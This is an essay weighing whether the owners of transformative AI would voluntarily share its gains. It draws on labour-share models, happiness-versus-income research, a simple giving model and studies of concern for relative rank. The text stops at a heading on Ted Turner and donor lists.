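# Would the controllers of transformative AI share its gains voluntarily?

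## Why the question matters and what would answer it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Several companies are trying to build it. If they succeed, a fairly small group will own or control it: founders, large shareholders, board members and, in some scenarios, governments. These controllers could become richer than anyone has ever been. Voluntary sharing means giving away part of those gains when no law or enforceable contract requires it. How much their choice would matter depends on what happens to jobs, which are most people's main source of income.

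### How AI could move income from workers to owners

A country's income goes partly to workers and partly to the owners of capital (machines, buildings, software, and shares in the firms that hold these things). In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel (2025) put the owners' share in developed countries at between 20% and 40%, historically. They argue that it has stayed in that range because machines have needed people to operate them. As owners accumulate capital, each extra machine earns them less, and workers can command higher wages because they are scarcer relative to machines. Economists call capital and labour complements when they depend on each other in this way. Capable enough AI and robots would make them substitutes, because robots could run a factory without people. Owners could then keep adding machines without running short of labour, and their share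 of income would climb towards 100%.

Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out the end point in a formal model. Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. In the simplest version, computers can do every kind of work, and total output Y settles at

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is all the computing power in the economy, H is the computing power it would take to replicate everything human workers do, and A is the output that one unit of computing power yields. Each worker earns the value of the computing power that he or she saves. Labour's share of income is therefore H / (Q + H). H barely changes, while Q keeps growing. When the two are equal, workers get half of all income; when Q is 99 times H, they get 1%.

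Labour's share of income can shrink without wages falling. In Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below their level before AI, because people could always go on producing with one another. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, and it covers workers as a group, so particular trades can still lose badly. Rudolf Laine's *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) assumes instead that almost all human labour loses its market value. Ordinary people would then need outside help to survive, whereas under Restrepo's assumptions they would need it to share in the growth.

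Recent American figures look like an early version of this shift, but they are weak evidence for it. *Productivity and Costs* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) puts labour's share of output at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (Axios, 2026) reports that pay and benefits fell from 58% of gross domestic income in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, while corporate profits rose from 7.2% to 11.7%. Most of that decline came before the AI boom. In *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says that most of the productivity gains behind the latest figures also came before the boom, and credits them to older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending.

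If wages stop giving most people a share of the gains from growth, people could still get one by owning capital, taxing those who own it, or receiving gifts from them. Ownership is very uneven. By Trammell and Patel's figures, the wealthiest 1% of Americans hold 54% of the publicly traded shares owned by households, and the poorer half hold 1%. About 42% of Americans hold none. Less wealthy people often have much of their wealth in a house, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an AI supply chain. The fastest-growing AI firms are often private, which shuts small investors out. Governments could tax all of this wealth, but capital moves abroad far more easily than workers do. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, steeply progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme, "assuming the rich do not become unprecedentedly philanthropic".

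### The optimistic argument

Some people think that the rich would not need to become unprecedentedly generous for the gains to be shared. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made this argument as a joke around New Year 2026 in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. The post addressed well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared ending up in a "permanent underclass" below the owners of AI fortunes. Alexander wrote that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, so the worst case for these readers was owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. After many objections, Alexander restated the argument seriously in *Open Thread 415* (2026).

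The argument begins with enormous growth. Alexander considers an economy 100 times today's size, which he compares to the industrial revolution, and one a million times today's size, which he associates with settling the solar system.

Owners then run short of things to want. Economists call the extra wellbeing a person gets from one more dollar its marginal utility, and generally expect it to fall as the person gets richer. Satiation is the point where it reaches zero or close to it. In an earlier essay, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), Alexander imagined a future where only prestige goods are left to buy, such as land on Earth or relics from before AI.

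At that point the giver would barely notice the loss from a gift, so slight goodwill is enough to motivate one. The faster marginal utility falls, the less goodwill is needed.

If the economy grew to 100 times its current size, 2% of its output would be twice everything the world produces now. Divided equally among today's population, that would give each person twice today's average income.

| Future economy (today = 1) | Share that matches today's whole output | Worth of 2%, in multiples of today's output |
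|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 1% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 20,000 |

Alexander estimates that Americans redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, so he expects future redistribution to meet a threshold of 1% or less. Because he counts both channels, his claim is safer than one about charity alone. But if the economy grows only tenfold, as in the top row of the table, 2% comes to a fifth of today's output, and the argument fails unless owners give far more than people give now.

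Sceptics mostly accept the arithmetic. In a similar calculation, Laine finds that if American billionaires spent 1% of their wealth on people abroad, their wealth would have to double 16 times before that 1% could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. If the economy doubled every few months, this would not take long.

There is less evidence for the goodwill. Alexander mentions that many people getting rich in AI have expressed interest in charity after the transition. Amodei could withdraw his promise without legal penalty. Noreena Hertz, who leads research on AI at the UCL Policy Lab, has collected examples of other AI leaders talking about abundance for all. Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income" from the state. Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed a fund that would tax large companies and private land at 2.5% a year and pay every American adult a dividend. Under both schemes,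 governments would distribute the money, rather than Musk or Altman giving it voluntarily.

### The sceptical reply

The sceptics mainly dispute satiation, the idea that the owners would reach a point where they had enough. A person can have enough food or houses, but some wants, such as the desire for rank, have no natural end. The value of a positional good to its owner depends on having more or better than other people, and growth cannot make everyone first. Alexander concedes that a neighbour with "a 20% bigger moon" might grate on some people, though he treats this as a matter of pride. Rank could matter more among the owners themselves, since every gift works against the wish to have the largest fortune.

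Control is another such want. A commenter on Laine's essay on the forum LessWrong singles out "scope sensitive" preferences, meaning goals for which more resources are always better. Someone with these preferences has reason to gather as much power as possible. Such goals can still be generous. An owner with a grand plan for humanity may hold on to money as tightly as a miser does, believing that others would use it less well.

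Generous owners may also hold a shrinking share of wealth over time. Trammell and Patel argue that in a fully automated economy nearly everything eventually belongs to those who start out rich, save the most and invest for the long run, and giving money away reduces saving. If two owners start with equal fortunes, and one fortune grows at 20% a year while the other grows at 15% because its owner gives the difference away, the first will be about eight times as large as the second after 50 years. A few generous founders would therefore not settle whether the gains are shared, because their portion of the owners' total wealth would shrink.

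Today's billionaires offer a test, because they already have more than they could spend on themselves. If people naturally gave away wealth they didn't need, billionaires should be giving away most of theirs. Many have promised to do so at death, but that is weaker evidence of willingness to share, because by then they can't use the money themselves.

A separate worry is that the owners may no longer need everybody else. Laine points out that states since the industrial revolution have had selfish reasons to treat people well, because an educated, prosperous and fairly free population made them stronger, and workers or soldiers who withdrew their help could do real damage. Once AI runs the economy and the army, he argues, freedom and plenty would depend on the benevolence of the state or of "AI plutocrats". His advice is to "lock in that benevolence while we have leverage". Hertz also expects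 little from waiting because, she writes, beneficiaries rarely volunteer to dilute their stakes once ownership has settled. She compares hoping they will to asking Victorian mill owners to invent the welfare state.

Trammell and Patel are less gloomy. They think democracy could outlast the need for labour, partly because the power to destroy may stay widely spread even when a few people control production. They also think redistribution would become easier while democracy lasts, since nobody would need high pay as a reason to work hard. A reply beneath their essay objects that engineered diseases, their example of such destructive power, threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. The objection seems right, but elections and courts would still work for as long as officials obey them.

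Simon Lermen (2026), in *On Owning Galaxies*, doubts that property rights would survive the transition to transformative AI, and he attributes the belief that AI shares will one day buy galaxies to a lack of imagination. If he is right, the generosity of shareholders hardly matters. The question matters only if people keep control of AI and the law still recognises who owns what.

Within those futures, the two camps are closer than their tone suggests. They disagree more about how much it matters who decides than about whether the poor would have enough to eat. Laine says that, with strong enough AI, material comfort is not his main concern. Alexander calls coups by AI executives and rule by a tiny number of people "serious concerns", but treats them as problems of democracy and freedom rather than poverty.

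### Four questions about any act of sharing

Much of the confusion comes from treating "sharing" as one thing. Owners' gifts can differ in how large they are, who receives them, when they arrive, and whether recipients get a say over the underlying assets.

How much is enough depends on growth, as the table shows, and on whether the percentage is of the controllers' income or the world's. If the controllers receive half of the world's income, they must give 4% of theirs to supply 2% of the world's.

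Sharing the gains with people outside the countries that host AI companies is harder. Laine thinks that governments, even the American one, would find it difficult to extend a basic income to non-citizens, and Hertz says that AI founders have been strikingly quiet about who would pay for everyone else. Private donors may have an advantage here because they can send money abroad without first winning an election, but they are equally free to give it all to a favourite university.

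Timing matters because people can lose their jobs long before the economy is 100 times larger. Alexander accepts that workers in the first industries to be automated may be numerous and may have a very bad time, possibly for longer than their savings last. A gift 30 years later would not help them cover their rent in the meantime. Money set aside for charity doesn't have to reach anyone soon either. US law generally requires a private foundation, a charity that one donor or family funds and usually runs, to pay out about 5% of its assets a year. Trammell and Patel expect returns in an automated economy to be many times that rate, so a foundation could meet the requirement and keep growing indefinitely.

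Talk of generosity makes it easiest to overlook the question of who keeps control. Hertz observes that Altman wants governments to socialise the returns from AI while the chips, models and platforms stay in private hands. The public would receive payments, but the owners would still make the decisions, and they could stop the payments if these were voluntary. Trammell and Patel similarly argue, in discussing taxes, that redistributing income can equalise what people consume, but that only spreading ownership of capital spreads what they call "real power".

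The sections that follow apply all four questions to experiments, fortunes, corporate promises and contracts, and a good answer to one question does not answer the others. Much of the evidence comes from today's billionaires, who are an imperfect guide to future AI owners. Billionaires still need employees, customers and tolerable relations with governments, and a reputation for generosity helps with all of these. An owner whose machines do the work might lose that motive. But AI owners might also be able to double the income of everyone on Earth with 2% of the world's output, which no billionaire has ever been able to do, and people who would not give up half their fortune might give up 2% of it.

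## Does money stop mattering to the very rich?

The optimistic argument depends on the owners of AI fortunes reaching satiation, the point where more money does almost nothing for them. Researchers have looked for that point by asking people what they earn and how happy they are. They measure happiness both as emotional wellbeing, which is how good or bad people feel from moment to moment, and as life evaluation, which is how people rate their life when they stop to think about it. Most of the dispute over satiation concerns emotional wellbeing.

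### What a straight line means on these charts

Researchers in this field nearly always chart happiness against the logarithm of income. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from $20,000 to $40,000 is as long as the step from $200,000 to $400,000. A straight line on such a chart has the equation

happiness = a + b × ln(income)

where a and b are constants and ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln(2 × income) equals ln(income) + ln 2, doubling any income adds the same amount of happiness, b × ln 2, or about 0.69b.

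Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, defend this scale by citing Weber's Law, which says that in perception people respond more to percentage changes than to absolute ones. They write that a $100 raise means less to a financial executive than to someone on the minimum wage, but that doubling their incomes might affect both similarly.

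On such a line, an extra dollar adds b divided by income, an amount that keeps falling as people get richer but never reaches zero. Someone with $15 million a year gets a thousandth as much from a dollar as someone with $15,000. On a chart in ordinary dollars, the line becomes a curve that looks almost flat at high incomes. Kahneman and Deaton complain that people have often mistaken this flatness for proof that money stops mattering.

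Killingsworth (2024), in *The Price of Happiness*, points out that real incomes differ by multiples large enough to offset the falling value of each additional dollar. He adds that if happiness follows the logarithm of income, philanthropy that moves money from rich people to poor people should raise total happiness a great deal. This is a good reason to share only for owners who care about total happiness.

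### The $75,000 plateau and the argument over it

Kahneman and Deaton used more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey that questioned 1,000 Americans a day in 2008 and 2009. Respondents answered yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether they had felt a lot of enjoyment, worry or sadness, and rated their life on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best). Emotional wellbeing rose with log income up to about $75,000 a year and then stopped rising, but ladder scores kept rising above that level. People with more than $120,000 a year scored 0.23 higher than people with $90,000 to $120,000, who scored 0.23 higher than people with $60,000 to $90,000.

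The well-known $75,000 threshold for happiness is only the midpoint of an income band. The study put everyone earning above $120,000 in a single group, so it couldn't distinguish billionaires from successful dentists.

In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) used a smartphone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults "How do you feel right now?" at random moments. They gave 1.7 million answers on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Happiness rose by 0.109 standard deviations per unit of log income among people with incomes up to $80,000 a year, and by 0.110 among people with higher incomes, so he found no plateau.

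Killingsworth suspected that earlier studies had found a plateau in happiness because they used yes-or-no questions. In those studies, well over 80% of higher earners' answers were already the happiest available, so people who became happier had no way to show it. In his own study, only 5.5% of answers were at the top of the scale.

Daniel Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth then worked on the disagreement together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the three accepted that average happiness keeps rising with income and looked for Kahneman's plateau in the smartphone data. They ranked the people in each income band from least to most happy and compared happiness at each rank across the bands. At the 15th percentile, near the unhappy end, happiness rose by 1.90 points (out of 100) per unit of log income up to $100,000, and by 0.34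 points above that, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile the figures were 1.33 and 1.21, so the rise hardly slowed. At the 85th percentile, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it.

So the plateau was real, but only among the unhappiest 15% to 20% of people. The three researchers suggest that a high income may not relieve the misery of heartbreak, bereavement or clinical depression. They say Kahneman and Deaton's Gallup questions measured unhappiness, much as a memory test so easy that most elderly patients pass it would measure dementia.

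Both sides agree that the effect is small. On a 100-point scale, median happiness was about five points higher at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000. Those incomes are roughly four doublings apart, so the difference is a little over one point per doubling. In the Gallup data, a fourfold difference in income had less than a third of the effect of a headache.

Bennedsen (2024) soon challenged this settlement in *Income and emotional well-being*. The joint analysis had allowed the slope to change at $100,000, a figure the researchers took from the 2010 study and adjusted for inflation. Bennedsen instead used a standard statistical procedure on the same data to find the breaking point where two straight lines fit best. It fell between $175,000 and $250,000. Above roughly $200,000, he found no further rise in well-being for either happy or unhappy people.

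Bennedsen is rightly cautious about this result. Only about 9% of the sample reported $250,000 or more, and the data sort them into three income bands, so the flat stretch is fitted to only three groups. His model also assumes exactly one break. The result shows that the smartphone data can't rule out a plateau at incomes that many AI engineers already exceed. But it concerns only feelings, and people may keep rating their lives more highly as income rises, even after their moods stop improving.

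The best evidence for a plateau in life evaluation comes from Jebb, Tay and colleagues (2018), in *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world*. They used the Gallup World Poll, with 1.7 million respondents in 164 countries, and fitted flexible curves instead of straight lines. Worldwide, life evaluation stopped rising at an income of $95,000 and positive emotions at $60,000, while negative emotions stopped falling at $75,000. The turning point for life evaluation ranged from $35,000 in Latin America to $125,000 in Australia and New Zealand, and was $105,000 in Northern America.

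These figures are household income divided by the square root of the number of people in the household, so a family of four would need $190,000 to reach the global turning point.

Only 12,800 people, about 1% of those in the main analysis, had incomes above the global point, so the top of these curves rests on little data. These people rated their lives at 7.40 on average, slightly below the 7.58 that the curve reaches at the global point. Gallup had filled in about 14% of the income figures from other respondents because people declined to give their own. When Jebb and colleagues left these figures out, most turning points moved by no more than $5,000 to $10,000.

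Later evidence is mostly against a plateau. *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it* (2023) reports that extra income adds less and less to life evaluation but never stops adding to it. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (2025) applied algorithms that can fit a curve of any shape to German, British and American survey data, and the results were close to the familiar logarithmic line. *Economic development and emotional well-being* (2026) follows 33 European countries over time and links economic growth to better everyday feelings as well as to life satisfaction. It attributes earlier weak results partly to crude measures of emotion, much as Killingsworth did. None of these studies covers the very rich. The German and British curves, for instance, stop at 180,000 euros or pounds a year.

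### Millionaires, and 49 people from the Forbes list

Roughly a thousand of the 260 million or so adults in the United States are billionaires. A random survey of 450,000 Americans would include about two of them, and they would be in the same top income band as thousands of doctors and lawyers. Killingsworth's app offered income bands up to "more than $100,000,000", but only 1.2% of his sample, about 400 people, reported more than $500,000, so he treated them as one group. Rich people are also less likely to answer surveys.

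*The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) got around this by using two surveys that a market research firm ran for a large financial institution in 2012 and 2013. The first covered 2,129 people with at least $1.5 million each, across 17 countries, and the second covered 2,026 people with at least $1 million each.

More money made little difference within either group. In the first survey, people with $3 million to $7.9 million were no more satisfied with life than people with $1.5 million to $2.9 million. People with $8 million to $14.9 million were slightly more satisfied, but the difference for people above $15 million was not statistically significant. The averages for all four bands were between 5.79 and 5.97 on a 7-point scale. In the second survey, only people with $10 million or more scored clearly higher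 than the rest, and the averages ranged from 7.72 to 8.03 out of 10. People who had earned their money were a little happier than people who had inherited or married into it.

The second survey also asked the millionaires how much more wealth would move them up one point on the happiness scale. 37% said that no increase would, 22% said double their current wealth and 18% said 50% more. Those who thought money could help, and who weren't already near the top of the scale, then said how much they would need to reach a perfect 10. The most common answer was ten times their current wealth, followed by five times. Richer millionaires gave much the same answers as poorer ones, so the sum they think they need grows with their fortune, as it would if they judged gains relative to what they already had.

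Killingsworth's later study suggests instead that money still matters to the very rich. He compared his sample of 33,000 working Americans with two groups of wealthy people from earlier research. CBS News' *Yes, money can buy happiness* gives their average wellbeing on a scale from 1 to 7: about 4 for people earning $30,000 or less, above 5 for people earning about $500,000, and close to 6 for multimillionaires. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, the gap in wellbeing between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners. In BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024), Killingsworth concludes that the link between money and wellbeing "continues far up the economic ladder".

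The data on wealthy people in this comparison are weak. One group, millionaires from around the world, appears to be Donnelly and colleagues' first sample, since CBS News gives the same wealth band that they report as the median. The other group comes from the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. The only such sample that Donnelly and colleagues could find was a 1985 study of 49 people worth more than $125 million each. If Killingsworth used that study, everything he found about the super-rich depends on how those 49 people answered a questionnaire about 40 years ago.

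The two halves of the data also don't follow a single trend. In the CBS figures, satisfaction is a little more than one point higher at an income of about $500,000 than at about $30,000. That is four doublings of income, so satisfaction rises by roughly a quarter of a point per doubling. The richest band in Donnelly and colleagues' first survey had at least five times the wealth of the poorest, which is more than two doublings. At the same rate, the bands should differ by half a point or more, but they differed by at most 0.18. So satisfaction jumps between Killingsworth's high earners and the millionaires, but varies little among the millionaires. Some of the jump may come from comparing different surveys, countries and ages.

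The flat scores among millionaires don't prove satiation either. Scores near 6 on a 7-point scale have little room to rise, the same problem that misled Kahneman and Deaton. Wealth is also a poor stand-in for income, since more than a third of the people in the first survey reported personal incomes below $50,000. Killingsworth told CBS News that it is "hard to say" whether happiness eventually levels off.

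All these studies compare different people at one time, so they can't show that the money causes the happiness. Happier people are also more likely to finish college, get promoted and earn more. Lottery winners would make a better test, but Donnelly and colleagues note that past studies covered few big winners. One study found that 22 people who had won about $480,000 on average were no happier than their neighbours. Another followed 137 people who had won about $200,000 on average. They were more stressed in the year of the win and slightly better off after two years. Those sums are far too small for us to infer how giving away half a fortune would affect a billionaire.

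### From satiation to giving

If happiness follows the logarithm of income all the way up, an owner who gave away half of their income, whatever its size, would lose a little over one point of happiness out of 100. That seems a small loss for helping a great many people. Whether the owner would accept it depends on how much the gift helps the recipients and how much the owner cares about them, and a simple model can combine these two factors.

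One owner has a yearly income W and gives away an amount g. Everyone else, N people in all, earns Y in total. They have equal incomes and share the gift equally, so each ends up with (Y + g)/N. The owner weighs the wellbeing of all these people together at a fraction t of his or her own. If t is 0.1, a rise in everyone else's wellbeing matters to the owner a tenth as much as an equal rise in the owner's own. With logarithmic utility, the owner picks the g that makes this sum as large as possible:

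ln(W − g) + t × ln((Y + g)/N)

Giving one more dollar costs the owner 1/(W − g) and brings a benefit of t/(Y + g). The owner should keep giving until the two are equal:

t/(Y + g) = 1/(W − g)

Multiplying out gives tW − tg = Y + g, and therefore

g = (tW − Y)/(1 + t)

If tW is smaller than Y, the owner loses more than they gain by giving away even the first dollar, so they do best to give nothing.

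Gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, is roughly $100 trillion today. If Y equals that and t = 0.1, the owner gives nothing until W passes $1,000 trillion, ten times everyone else's combined income. At W = $2,000 trillion, the gift is (200 − 100)/1.1, or about $91 trillion, which is 4.5% of the owner's income. As W grows, the share rises towards a limit of t/(1 + t), or 9.1%.

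Even an owner this grudging might give enough to support Scott Alexander's argument. In his example, the economy grows to 100 times today's size. If one owner received all the growth, they would give away about $809 trillion, and everyone else's income would rise ninefold. But if t were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same owner would give nothing.

The outcome changes completely if money loses its value faster. Suppose that marginal utility falls as the square of income, so that someone with twice the income gets a quarter as much from an extra dollar, instead of half as much. One more dollar given now costs the owner 1/(W − g)² and brings a benefit of tN/(Y + g)². Setting these equal and taking square roots gives

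Y + g = k(W − g), where k = √(tN)

and so g = (kW − Y)/(1 + k). With 8 billion recipients and t still at 0.1, k is about 28,300. Giving starts at an income of Y/k, which is about $3.5 billion a year. An owner with $10 billion a year gives about $6.5 billion of it, or 65%. However much richer owners become, they keep only a little over $3.5 billion a year, at least until their gifts have raised everyone else's income noticeably, and give away the rest.

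The owner is equally caring in both cases. Spreading t = 0.1 over 8 billion people makes each stranger's wellbeing count for one part in 80 billion of the owner's own, so the owner starts to give once a dollar is worth 80 billion times as much to the average recipient as to the owner. With logarithmic utility that takes an income 80 billion times the average, and with the steeper curve about 283,000 times the average is enough. Curves between the two give results in between:

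| Marginal utility falls as income to the power of | A dollar's value after income doubles | Yearly income at which giving starts | Highest share of income given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 50% | $1,000 trillion | 9.1% |
| 1.25 | 42% | $6.6 trillion | 94% |
| 1.5 | 35% | $232 billion | 99.8% |
| 2 | 25% | $3.5 billion | Nearly 100% |

Whether owners give depends mainly on how fast satiation sets in, and much less on modest differences in how caring they are. Making the owner ten times as caring cuts the starting income tenfold in the top row and only about threefold in the bottom row. Moving from the top row to the bottom, where satiation sets in faster, cuts it by a factor of about 283,000.

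Most of the surveys fit the top row of the table for incomes up to a few hundred thousand dollars a year. Killingsworth found that happiness rose as much with each doubling of income above $80,000 as below it, and Kahneman and Deaton's ladder scores also kept rising in equal steps. If marginal utility fell with the square of income, going from $50,000 to $100,000 would add as much wellbeing as all possible income above $100,000. If Bennedsen's plateau is right, owners with any goodwill at all would give away everything above about $200,000 a year, because they would lose nothing by it. That is more generous than the bottom row implies. The millionaire surveys are weak evidence that the curve bends somewhere above a few million dollars, and there are no data for incomes of $3.5 billion a year.

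People decide how much to give based on what they expect money to do for them, and those expectations can be wrong. Many of the millionaires surveyed by Donnelly and colleagues thought they would need five or ten times their current wealth to be perfectly happy, although people who already had that much were barely happier. An owner who doesn't realize that more money would no longer make them happier will therefore act as if it still would.

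AI owners may also care about money more than most people do. In Killingsworth's data, the happiness of people who rated money as important rose more than four times as steeply with income as that of people who didn't.

### What the model leaves out

The owner in the model gives everyone the same sum, which wastes most of it on people who are fairly comfortable. A real donor could give to the poorest instead. With logarithmic utility, a donor would find it worthwhile to give to someone living on $700 a year, just under $2 a day, once the donor's own income reached $56 trillion, instead of $1,000 trillion. With the steeper curve, the threshold falls from $3.5 billion to about $200 million, which some people already earn. Giving would also start sooner if AI made everyone else poorer. If Y fell to $10 trillion, the owner with logarithmic utility would start giving at an income of $100 trillion.

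Splitting the fortune among several owners discourages giving. The owner with $2,000 trillion a year gave away $91 trillion. If two equally caring owners have $1,000 trillion each, and each thinks only about the people who own nothing, neither gives anything, though each would be glad if the other gave. An agreement between them could fix this, but the giving would then no longer depend on separate acts of goodwill.

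People also enjoy giving. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which spending money on others made people happier than spending it on themselves, and the rich Americans in the 1985 study said money added to their happiness when they used it to help others and the world. An owner who enjoys giving will start at a lower income than the formula implies. But this pleasure may come more from the act of giving than from the amount, in which case a gift of 1% could provide most of it.

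Control and rank could keep money important to the very rich. When Killingsworth asked people how much they felt in control of their lives, their answers accounted for 74% of the link between income and happiness. He offered this as a speculative explanation, and he was asking about ordinary lives. If it holds for the very rich, they may want money for the freedom and power it brings even after they have bought everything they want. The formula leaves out rank, because an owner's wellbeing in the model depends only on the money they keep, not on how much other owners keep.

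## Do the rich want more, or more than others?

Some owners may care about having more than the next owner, and growth can't give that to all of them. Boyce, Brown and Moore, in *Money and Happiness*, measure a person's place in a group with a simple ratio:

relative rank = number of people who earn less / number of other people in the group

The top earner scores 1, the bottom earner scores 0, and the average is one half no matter how rich the group becomes. One person's score can rise only if someone else's falls. If AI multiplied every income by 100, nobody's score would change.

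Positional goods work the same way. Sara Solnick, who studies them with David Hemenway, gave Harvard Magazine the example of cosmetic surgery. If looks matter only by comparison, each person who has surgery raises the standard for everyone else. An owner with wants like these might never be rich enough to give money away painlessly.

### How much people care about rank

*Is More Always Better?* (Solnick and Hemenway, 1998) asked 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year and others $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 and others $200,000. About half chose the first, giving up half their possible income to earn more than others. Respondents cared most about relative position for attractiveness and intelligence, and least for vacation time. *Do You Prefer Having More or More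 than Others?* (Grolleau and Saïd, 2008) found mostly similar answers in France.

Those choices were hypothetical, but Erzo Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005) looked for the same concern in people's real lives. It matched a survey that questioned the same Americans in the late 1980s and again in the early 1990s with average earnings in each person's area. Among people with equal incomes, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about as much lost happiness as an equal fall in a person's own income. The link was stronger among people who socialised more with their neighbours, which suggests that comparison was at least part of the cause.

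Boyce and colleagues tested whether income rank or income itself better predicts life satisfaction, using 86,679 answers from about 12,000 British adults between 1997 and 2004. Life satisfaction was 0.29 standard deviations higher at the top of the income ranking than at the bottom. In an equation that included both rank and the logarithm of income, rank still predicted satisfaction but income did not.

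Rank predicted satisfaction only slightly better than log income did. Combined with facts such as age, marriage and employment, rank accounted for 8.38% of the variation in satisfaction and log income for 8.26%. Rank and income rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. If rank is what matters, the rising lines in the last section partly reflect people's places in the income order, and growth would not move everyone up those lines. But the study of 33 European countries described there did link growth to better feelings, so rank is unlikely to be all that matters.

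*Inequality at Work* (Card, Mas and colleagues, 2011) provides better evidence that comparison causes unhappiness, using an experiment. In 2008 a newspaper, the Sacramento Bee, put the pay of California's state employees online. The researchers emailed a random selection of employees at three University of California campuses about the website. A few days later they surveyed all employees at those campuses, including those they hadn't emailed. The email raised use of the site from 19% to almost 50%.

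Among the 6,411 people in the analysis, satisfaction fell by a tenth of a standard deviation for those paid below the median for their department and type of job. Among them, the share who were very likely to look for another job rose by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. People above the median became no happier. Most of the harm fell on the lowest-paid quarter, and it followed their rank more closely than the size of the pay gap. Only about one employee in five answered the survey, but the emails were sent to employees chosen at random, so differences between those who did and didn't receive one are unlikely to explain the result.

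Learning that they rank high doesn't seem to make people more willing to share. *Richer (and Holier) Than Thou?* (Karadja, Möllerström and Seim, 2017) surveyed Swedes, most of whom thought they were poorer relative to others than they were, and told some of them their true position. Those who learned that they were richer than they had thought wanted less redistribution. The change came from people who already leaned to the right, thought that taxes harm the economy, and credited success to effort more than luck. Many founders probably credit their own success to effort more than luck too. They could still be generous, since people who oppose taxes can still give money away.

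Moene, Barth and Finseraas, in *Rank vs Income*, use American and Norwegian data to separate the effects of income and rank on support for redistribution. When people's incomes rise and their rank stays the same, they want less redistribution. Growth that raised all incomes at the same rate would put everyone in that position.

Other people's wealth doesn't always make people less happy. Card and colleagues cite Kuhn and others, who found that people were no less happy after their neighbours won the lottery, and Stevenson and Wolfers, who found that absolute income mattered more than relative income. The economist John Ifcher points to a handful of studies in which other people's income both helps and harms wellbeing. For example, richer neighbours may make someone envious but also pay for better schools.

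### Whom do billionaires compare themselves with?

These studies mostly concern people on ordinary incomes. The employees in the California experiment earned about $67,000 on average. Chris Boyce told Medical Xpress (2010) that earning £1 million a year appears not to be enough if your friends all earn £2 million, but he was extrapolating, since most of the people he studied earned far less.

People tend to compare themselves with those around them. At the Los Angeles campus, 87% of the employees who visited the pay website because of the email looked up colleagues in their own department, and only about a quarter looked up well-known employees. Billionaires may likewise compare themselves with other billionaires. If they compared themselves with the whole population instead, the desire for rank would support the optimists' case, because someone already richer than 99.9% of the country has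 only the remaining 0.1% left to overtake.

The size of that group makes a great difference. Boyce and colleagues found that their equation fitted best when each person above counted 1.75 times as much as each person below, which changes the ratio to

felt rank = people below / (people below + 1.75 × people above)

In a group of 400, the richest person scores 1 and the second richest scores 398/399.75, or 0.996, so falling from first to second barely changes the score. In a group of three, the second richest scores 1/2.75, or 0.36, so the same fall lowers the score by nearly two thirds. Nobody has estimated this formula for billionaires, but it shows why a founder who thinks mainly of two hated rivals might be more reluctant to give up money than one who thinks of the whole Forbes list.

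There is little direct evidence on how much the rich care about having more than others. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a 2005 survey in which Solnick and Hemenway found that higher earners were neither more nor less likely to choose relative position. In *Reference Income & Well-Being*, an unsigned analysis of 2.1 million Gallup interviews, middle earners rated their lives 0.13 points lower in the richest American counties than in the poorest, but for high earners the difference was only 0.01 points. That could mean high earners care less about rank, or that they don't compare themselves with people in their county.

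Millionaires' statements fit a desire for rank, but they don't prove it. In the survey by Donnelly and colleagues, the sum that millionaires thought they needed for perfect happiness grew with their fortunes. Perhaps people who get richer start comparing themselves with richer people, or they may think in multiples of what they have, without comparing themselves with anyone. In a Fidelity survey covered by The Journal, an Irish news site, 42% of millionaires gave $7.5 million as their target. Sanjiv Mirchandani, who ran a Fidelity subsidiary, said that the more you have, "the more you realise how much more you need".

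Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, argues that comparison also spreads down from the top. When the richest people build bigger houses, those just below them start to see bigger houses as normal and build them too, and so on down the income scale. *Are Positional Externalities Different?* argues that this spending imposes real economic costs on other people, as well as bad feelings. Frank (2005) traces the concern with relative position to early famines, in which there was always some food, and it went to the people with relatively more resources. If he is right about how spending spreads, a few extravagant AI founders could reduce giving by thousands of employees with valuable shares, who would feel they had less to spare.

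### Ted Turner and the lists of donors

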